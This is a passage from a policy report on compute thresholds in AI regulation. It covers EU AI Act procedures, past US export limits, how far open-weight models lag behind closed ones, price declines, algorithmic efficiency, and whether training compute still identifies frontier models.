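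The Dutch company can argue in its notification that the model will not be among the most advanced. It must supply evidence, such as forecasts of benchmark scores, and the European Commission advises it to include details of the model's design and training data. The Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP and whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The company has a good case, because under the assumptions used for the table its run is less than a hundredth the size of the largest. It cannot succeed by promising strong safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the developer has to keep managing.

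The company's duties continue while the Commission considers these arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it tells the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, such as when further training makes the model much more capable than forecast. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first let the company respond to a draft decision.

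The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold for the upper tier if it finds that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones, or has as much impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include size, training data, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a widely used model might qualify even if several others are more capable.

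The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Article 52 provides no such procedure for a model that entered the upper tier through the compute presumption. Although the definition moves, a model that was at the frontier when its developer notified the Commission therefore has no clear way to leave the tier after falling far behind.

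Finally, the Commission can change the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, states that the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

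The EU system is therefore a hybrid. Developers must notify the Commission if a model exceeds a fixed compute threshold, but they can escape the heavier duties depending on how the model compares with the most advanced ones. If the threshold stays where it is, the paperwork will grow even if the number of models subject to the heavier duties does not. On Kumar and Manning's figures, about 48 new models would exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2028, but only about 15 would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run, so developers of more than 30 models might reasonably ask for an exemption that year.

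### The number that has not moved

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explained that the Commission might update the 10^25 FLOP threshold so that it kept singling out the most advanced models. At the time, training a model at that scale cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies had done it.

Pressure to change the threshold came soon. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, according to the MLex report *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and the Commission planned to brief member states that September. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that listed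 a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in 2026, did not change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in October, when Rijo (2026) described the law in *Explaining frontier model*.

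Legislators had agreed on that number in December 2023. Three years later, the law most often cited as a model for a moving threshold has the same number it started with. The Commission's delay doesn't show that the idea is unworkable, but a power to move the line is worth little to developers if officials do not use it. (California, whose legislators kept that power for themselves, has not changed its number either, though its law is much newer.)

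### Export limits on fast computers

The United States has much longer experience of raising a technical threshold. In the 1990s, the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export the faster ones to certain countries. MTOPS measured a machine's speed, whereas training compute measures the total work done, but the regulatory problem was similar. Manufacturers kept improving their products, and once-rare machines soon became ordinary.

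From January 1996, the limit for buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers. President Clinton announced increases in the civilian limit to 12,300 in 1999, to 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, and to 85,000 in January 2001. President George W. Bush announced an increase to 190,000 a year later. The civilian limit had grown 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

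Officials drew on a Stanford University study for their 1995 decision, rather than tying the limit to the world's fastest supercomputer. The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned the study, whose researchers looked for the performance level below which control was no longer practical because so many computers were on sale worldwide. Officials could defend a limit only if it was above that level and still low enough to catch machines that mattered for military work.

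The government raised the threshold often, but the increases still came late. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and made the president wait 180 days before raising that figure. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for designers and other professionals, as a machine the US government classed as a weapon. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

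Raising the limit also could not fix the flaws in MTOPS, the measure it was based on. In December 2000 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, judged the system ineffective, partly because buyers could link many ordinary computers into a powerful cluster. The Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with another measure in 2006.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration applied a similar idea to AI. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, which its developer keeps private, if training the model took more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one, even if the closed model's training compute exceeded the threshold.

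The second exemption made little difference at first, because Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models, was trained with only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But if a company had later released a much stronger open-weight model, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, closed models less powerful than that one would have become exempt without any official changing the 10^26 figure.

The reference point had a practical advantage because anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so a developer could compare its own model with the best open one without seeing a competitor's secrets. The reasoning also resembled that behind the computer controls, since there is little point in stopping an enemy from buying something weaker than what it can get for free. However, "less powerful" is no easier to define than "most advanced".

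In May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, so nobody learned how officials would make the comparison in a disputed case.

### Whether developers could know where they stand

The most common complaint about relative thresholds is that companies cannot plan around them. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes the criteria for rebutting the EU's presumption as qualitative and discretionary. It also points out that the Commission has wide latitude in deciding which models are the "most advanced".

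Building a time lag into the definition would remove much of the uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" (quoted in Rijo). The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests for high-risk capabilities.

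If a company starts a six-month training run in January, the Forum's definition will compare the finished model in July with models that were already in wide use the previous July. The company could have tested all of them before it began, and a rival's release in May would not affect whether the new model counts as frontier. The drawback is that the frontier group is larger, because it includes every model that beats last year's best, even if several newer ones are better.

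Regulators could do something similar with compute. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which a regulator looks up the largest existing model at the start of each quarter and applies the resulting threshold for that quarter. Three months is short compared with the time it takes to plan and train a large model, so updating the threshold annually would probably serve developers better. The factor of ten also provides some protection, because a run half the size of the largest would remain within a factor of ten of it until someone trained a model five times larger than the current largest, which takes about a year at the rate of growth Epoch AI reports.

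In this way, a relative threshold could become a published number, almost as clear as a fixed one. Developers would have to check it every year, as taxpayers check tax brackets. They could not know where the threshold would be three or four years ahead, which might matter to investors deciding whether to build a large data centre.

### Dependence on competitors' secrets

A threshold that moves with the most advanced models requires someone to know how much compute the largest training run used, and developers increasingly keep this information to themselves. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models on its list, and as speculative for ten. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. In tests on models with known training compute, this method was off by an average factor of 2.2.

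An error of that size could decide whether a company is covered. If regulators estimated the largest run of 2026 at 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP and were wrong by a factor of 2.2, the correct threshold could be as low as 1.1 × 10^26 or as high as 5.5 × 10^26. The medium-sized run in the earlier table, at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would be covered under the lower threshold and exempt under the higher one.

Regulators have better access to compute figures than outside researchers do. Companies must already report their estimated training compute to the European Commission when it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission could publish a rounded threshold based on the largest run without naming the company behind it. But the Commission may never learn of a model that a developer trains only for internal use or sells only outside the EU. A rule based on capabilities would not need compute figures, because regulators can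 test any model on the market. It would still miss stronger models that developers have not released, unless the law gives officials access to them.

A relative threshold is therefore more practical when it is based on models that anyone can examine. The Forum's comparison with models in wide use for a year meets this condition, as did the 2025 rule's open-weight reference point.

### Models that drop out without becoming safer

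GPT-4's training compute was well above a tenth of the largest run's in 2023 and would be far below a tenth in 2026. Whether an overtaken model remains dangerous depends on what it can do and what defences exist by then, and its rank is weak evidence of either.

A legislature could respond by applying each new threshold only to new models. Models already covered would remain so, but the covered group would no longer stay small. On Kumar and Manning's median figures, a relative threshold would add 60 models between 2025 and 2028. That is well below the 142 that a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would add, but far more than the handful that supporters have in mind. Developers would reduce the number somewhat by withdrawing old models, but they cannot recall open-weight ones.

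The export controls only partly justify exempting models that fall below a rising threshold. Officials raised the computer limits largely because foreign buyers could get similar machines anyway, and they did not have to show that the machines had become useless for designing weapons. Wide availability is a sensible reason to stop requiring an export licence, which works only if it keeps something out of a buyer's hands, but it is a weaker reason to stop requiring safety tests or incident reports. If 50 companies sell equally capable models, a report about a serious failure in one company's model may be useful to the other 49.

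A movable threshold also attracts lobbying. France and Germany's wish to reduce the regulatory burden on their own companies is a legitimate political aim, but it doesn't show how dangerous the exempted models would be. An official who raises the threshold to match a larger training run should be able to explain why models just below the new one need less attention than they did the year before.

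Kumar and Manning do not claim that a stable number of models makes relative thresholds better. They say the choice depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute used to train it or from how that amount compares with the frontier. It makes sense to focus on the most advanced models and move on as experience accumulates if the main danger is that nobody yet understands a new model's abilities. But if the danger begins at a particular level of skill, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, a threshold that rises past later models with that skill exempts models just as dangerous as the first.

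## How quickly frontier capabilities become commonplace, and why

A threshold that rises with the leading models will exempt many models as capable as those it once covered only if other developers catch up quickly. In 2026, the best open-weight models were three to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. In 2025, a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the leading models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell about 200-fold in less than two years.

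### The lag behind closed models

Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose weights stay private, by taking the best open-weight model available on a given day and finding how much earlier a closed model was equally good.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight one. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier study of 2023 to 2025.

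"Not significantly better" is a generous test. The researchers resampled their benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required its actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

The average gap in score was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the leading models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, so eight points is a little over six months of progress. Before then they gained about eight points a year, so the same gap was about a year of progress. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz wrote that an open-weight model announced by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026 was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser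 now". Because models now improve more each month, a lag can shrink in months while the difference in ability grows.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives a more recent figure, using a different index, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. An estimate made just after a big open-weight release will therefore show a smaller lag than one made just before.

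The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer lags. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in fields including cybersecurity, software and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI combined the results with a method from exam design. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is:

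pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task should be about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

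DeepSeek's own results had made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. The difference came from the choice of tests. On public mathematics contests, V4 Pro matched or slightly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, deliberately or not, which makes a trailing model look closer to the frontier than it is. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong using 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

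CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones, though the Chinese models in its recent evaluations had open weights. Its next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

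Others have measured the lag in cybersecurity separately. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), estimated it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Measurement | Period in 2026 | Lag of the best open-weight models |
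|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | June | 6 months |
| UK AISI, cybersecurity, quoted by Clark | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | October | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general index | December | 3 months |

About half a year is a reasonable estimate of how long frontier capabilities take to become commonplace. Raschka's estimate of three months is probably too low for work outside the benchmarks, and a new release only a month earlier also made the gap look smaller.

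### What one graphics card can run

Most people could not run the largest open-weight models at home. Amazon's Ergo, which led the American models in Raschka's comparison, has 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 550 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so Ergo would need at least 18 of them.

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single such card with the best models of any kind. It counted models with up to 40 billion parameters, which take up about 20 gigabytes at the same compression. It compared them on tests of science and general knowledge, a composite index, and a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI found that the small models, running on a card that cost less than $2,500, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It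 cautioned that the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings that runs to late October 2026, contains no update to the old estimate. That estimate is a weak guide to models that work as agents for hours, because its tests are mostly short questions, and a long task also uses memory to record what the agent has done so far.

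Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models, whatever their size, are about 4.4 months behind closed models on long tasks. (Mozilla campaigns for open AI.) The report assumes that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. When a closed model can complete half of all tasks that would take a person 12 hours, the best open-weight model should be able to complete half of those that would take a person about seven hours.

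### The price of what GPT-4 could do

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Epoch AI's price data list it at $37.50 per million tokens, the average price with three input tokens for every output token. The data also show the cheapest model that later matched GPT-4 on each of several tests.

| Test | GPT-4's score | Cheapest model to match it | Date | Price per million tokens | Reduction |
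|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.18 | 210-fold |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 33% | Phi-4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 310-fold |
| HumanEval (short programming exercises) | 67% | Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | $0.10 | 375-fold |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 1186 points | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | October 2024 | $0.07 | 540-fold |

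Some of these models match GPT-4 in only one respect. Llama 3.1 8B equalled it at programming exercises but scored 71% on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a better candidate for a replacement, since it beat GPT-4 on general knowledge, science and users' votes. If we use Gemini 2.0 Flash for the comparison, the price of matching GPT-4 fell about 210-fold in 23 months.

The price data end in early 2025. Since then, cheap models have improved a lot, but their price per token has not fallen much. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, released in August 2025, costs about $0.14 on the same average and scores 141 on the Epoch AI index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Almost any model a customer can buy now is more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023.

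Epoch AI found that the price of achieving a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. The steepest declines were the most recent, so they may not last. Epoch estimates from a fitted trend line that the price of matching GPT-4's score on the science questions fell 40-fold a year. The actual prices fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch's estimate is higher because the trend line starts above the first price and ends below the last.

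The price of matching an earlier model, GPT-3.5, on the MMLU benchmark fell similarly, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* made this 280-fold drop widely known.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper from MIT, estimates a much slower decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for frontier models. It uses the price of running a whole benchmark, which depends on how many tokens a model needs as well as on the price of each. Recent models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's model cost anywhere from 53% less to 41% more to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark, even though DeepSeek charged less for output tokens.

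Matching GPT-4's performance has become very cheap, even when the extra tokens are counted. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, another LessWrong post, compares models on 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 to run on them, while Llama 3.3 70B reached the same score for about $0.0014, roughly 430 times less.

A low price for an old capability does not show that many developers can build it. Google keeps the weights of Gemini 2.0 Flash private, and in principle one company could sell an old capability for almost nothing while no one else could train a model that had it.

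### Why old capabilities get cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training compute. They clean up the data, balance data and parameters better, or design models that use only some of their parameters for each token. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. *The Price of Progress* also puts algorithmic progress at around threefold a year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.

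At a threefold annual reduction, the compute C needed after t years to match a model that first took C₀ is:

C(t) = C₀ / 3^t

If the compute needed to match a model falls threefold each year, a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, close to the estimate for GPT-4, could be matched three years later with 2 × 10^25 / 27, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The required compute drops below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than eight months. After that, a company could train an equally capable model without having to notify the European Commission.

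The result depends heavily on the halving time, which Ho and colleagues put at between 5 and 14 months. After three years, the required compute would be about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP with a 5-month halving time and 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP with a 14-month one, a 25-fold difference.

Some estimates are far higher, including the one in the LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. That rate becomes implausible if extended very far, because after three years, training a GPT-4 equivalent would take about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A comment on the post points out that training compute used to be a good proxy for the resources a capability requires, but reasoning models shift some of that requirement to when people use them.

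Distillation lets developers reproduce a larger model's capabilities with little additional compute, which can make training efficiency seem to improve faster than it does. In June 2024 Google released Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model trained with 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fiftieth of GPT-4's compute. It scores 119.5 on the Epoch AI index, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.8, and their margins of error overlap. If the compute needed to match a given model fell threefold a year, it would have fallen only about fourfold in the 15 months since GPT-4's release. But Google distilled Gemma 2 9B from a larger model, and the 4.3 × 10^23 figure excludes the compute used to train that model.

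Chips also improve. If a dollar buys 30% more arithmetic each year, the cost of a fixed amount of training falls 2.2-fold over three years. Together with the 27-fold reduction from better algorithms, that cuts the cost about 59-fold, so a $50 million training run would cost about $850,000. For running models, the gains from new chips can be larger than the increase in raw arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But customers do not necessarily get the whole benefit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found demand for tokens growing much faster than supply, which tends to keep prices up.

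When a developer releases a model's weights openly, others can use the model without paying to train it. In July 2024 Llama 3.1 405B became the first open-weight model in the price data to match GPT-4's MMLU score, 16 months after GPT-4's release. Any cloud company with enough chips could then sell access to a model that good, and competition pushed the price towards the cost of running it. Other developers could also build on the weights, though they seldom get the full details of how an open model was trained. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

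The last cause is growth in spending. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Some of that spending pays for chips that smaller developers can rent, and a company with a larger budget can repeat an old training run even if its cost hasn't fallen. But the leading developers' budgets have grown too, and these developers spend most of the money on building models that nobody else has.

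### How the frontier moves and spreads at once

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of getting more performance from each dollar spent on training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone can get a better model for the same money, including the companies that were already ahead, so cheaper training does not simply let followers catch up.

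In a hypothetical example, a small laboratory can use 10^24 FLOP every year, while a leader starts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and increases its compute fivefold each year, roughly the recent rate for leading language models. Efficiency triples annually for both. Multiplying each developer's compute in year t by 3^t gives the amount it would have needed in year 0 to get the same result.

| Year | Compute needed to match the leader's first model | Small laboratory, in year-0 terms | Leader, in year-0 terms |
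|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^28 |

By the third year, the small laboratory can match the leader's first model without increasing its budget. But the leader's compute advantage, in year-0 terms, has grown from 20-fold to 2,500-fold. If the leader's budget had not grown, the advantage would have stayed at 20-fold. The leader's newest model is not 2,500 times better, because ability grows much more slowly than compute.

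Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes the same pattern in the market. Once an open-weight model can do a task, its cost drops enormously. But the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so many customers still pay for the best model.

Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the companies that spend the most on compute will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that governments and companies will have some time to prepare before those capabilities spread. They make an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling. If a model already reads printed invoices without mistakes, a more advanced model cannot do better, and other companies eventually catch up.

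The access effect undermines a fixed compute threshold, but because of the performance effect, regulators can keep using a relative threshold to identify a small leading group.

### Reasons to expect slower diffusion

The table gives the small laboratory the full benefit of better algorithms, which may be too optimistic. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the gains of 2012 to 2023, which Ho and colleagues' work implied were about 22,000-fold. Small experiments on individual improvements, together with results from other papers, accounted for less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from developers' switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so a company training at enormous scale gained thousands-fold, while a university group training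 a tiny model gained far less. Followers with big budgets can still catch up through better algorithms, but the access effect is weaker for those with small budgets.

Published lags also leave out models that the public cannot use. Epoch AI notes that closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so its estimate of the lag may be too short. In CAISI's July evaluation, for example, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's code into a working attack. Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, scored 38%, and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57%. GLM-5.2 was therefore 17 points behind the public model and 36 points behind the restricted one.

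An average can hide a wide gap on the hardest tasks. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested Moonshot's model on 41 flaws in the same software. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, whereas the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. It did better in a simulated attack on a company network, where it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed all 32 in one of ten attempts.

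US policy could also lengthen the lag. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

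The two governments disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. A US official told the agency that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. How much a crackdown could achieve depends on how much distillation contributed. Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and stronger on benchmarks than in practice, but also thought that Moonshot was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining. That would fit a company that had learned much from other models' answers, but it could also mean that Moonshot is good at post-training.

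Chips are the other target. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to rented chips.

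Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose Moonshot's models are two months behind when they come out. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next one arrives, and averages five. If it releases one a year, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight.

Releases from other developers would limit the overall damage to open-weight models. Mozilla reported in September that officials in Washington had considered banning open weights and decided against it, and Amazon released Ergo less than two weeks after the chip rule took effect. On Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. Even if every Chinese laboratory stopped publishing weights, anyone with enough hardware could still download and run a model about six months behind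 the best closed one.

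## Whether training compute still identifies the most capable models

Better algorithms help the leading companies as well as those trying to catch up. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than that.

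Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the figure as a side point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post responding mainly to an OpenAI proposal for limiting how fast AI companies advance. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress and argued that compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, gave the same figure that day. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models "used considerably less" and relays McCandlish's clarification that the totals include post-training.

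Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, and "most" allows for the largest ones to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from prices and hardware, said that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above that threshold, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it. Before the disclosure, Nesov had estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now takes seriously the possibility that the true figure was a quarter of that, or 7.5 × 10^25. If so, a regulator relying on the earlier estimate would have wrongly placed these models above the threshold.

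### How the state laws would count these models

California's SB 53 counts a developer's post-training compute as well as the original training run, and Anthropic's compute totals reportedly include both. A Claude model with a total below 10^26 FLOP is therefore probably not a frontier model in California, nor in New York or Illinois, whose laws follow SB 53. This is an inference from the statute and Anthropic's brief summary of its own records, and the details of how compute is counted could change it.

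It is not certain how much compute to count when a model is built on an earlier one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, continues pretraining it for another 3 × 10^25 and releases the result as a second version, then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning to make a third. SB 53 seems to require counting all three stages, which total 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and make the third version a frontier model. Counting only the training since the previous release would give 2 × 10^25. Nesov believes that both Anthropic and OpenAI continue pretraining existing models in this way.

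Reinforcement learning also raises the question of whether to count the compute a model uses to write its attempts at tasks. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Writing the attempts takes two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from them takes the usual six. Suppose a model uses 300 billion parameters for each token, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, and then writes and learns from 40 trillion tokens of attempts. Writing them takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and learning from them takes 7.2 × 10^25, which brings the total, including pretraining, to 1.16 × 10^26. Without the writing, the total is 9.2 × 10^25, which is below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. The natural reading of SB 53 includes both writing and learning, but a developer so close to the threshold has a reason to argue otherwise.

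Anthropic would probably remain a large frontier developer under SB 53 even if one of its Claude models fell below the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because its revenue is high enough and a single model above the threshold suffices. But the duties that the law attaches to each frontier model, such as the report on release, would be voluntary for the Claude model below the threshold. A company that kept all its models just below the threshold would not be a frontier developer at all, even if its models were as good as Anthropic's.

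### Large gains with almost the same pretraining

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining alone, so a lower loss is better. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, its loss over N tokens is:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Companies often report the same result as perplexity, which is e^L. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−0.90, or about 41%.

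Using more compute for pretraining usually reduces a model's loss, but Kaplan's post gives several examples in which a model's abilities depend on more than its loss. If they depended only on loss, regulators could still estimate them from compute after allowing for better algorithms. Kaplan measured ability on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
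|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the leading models' recent pace. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

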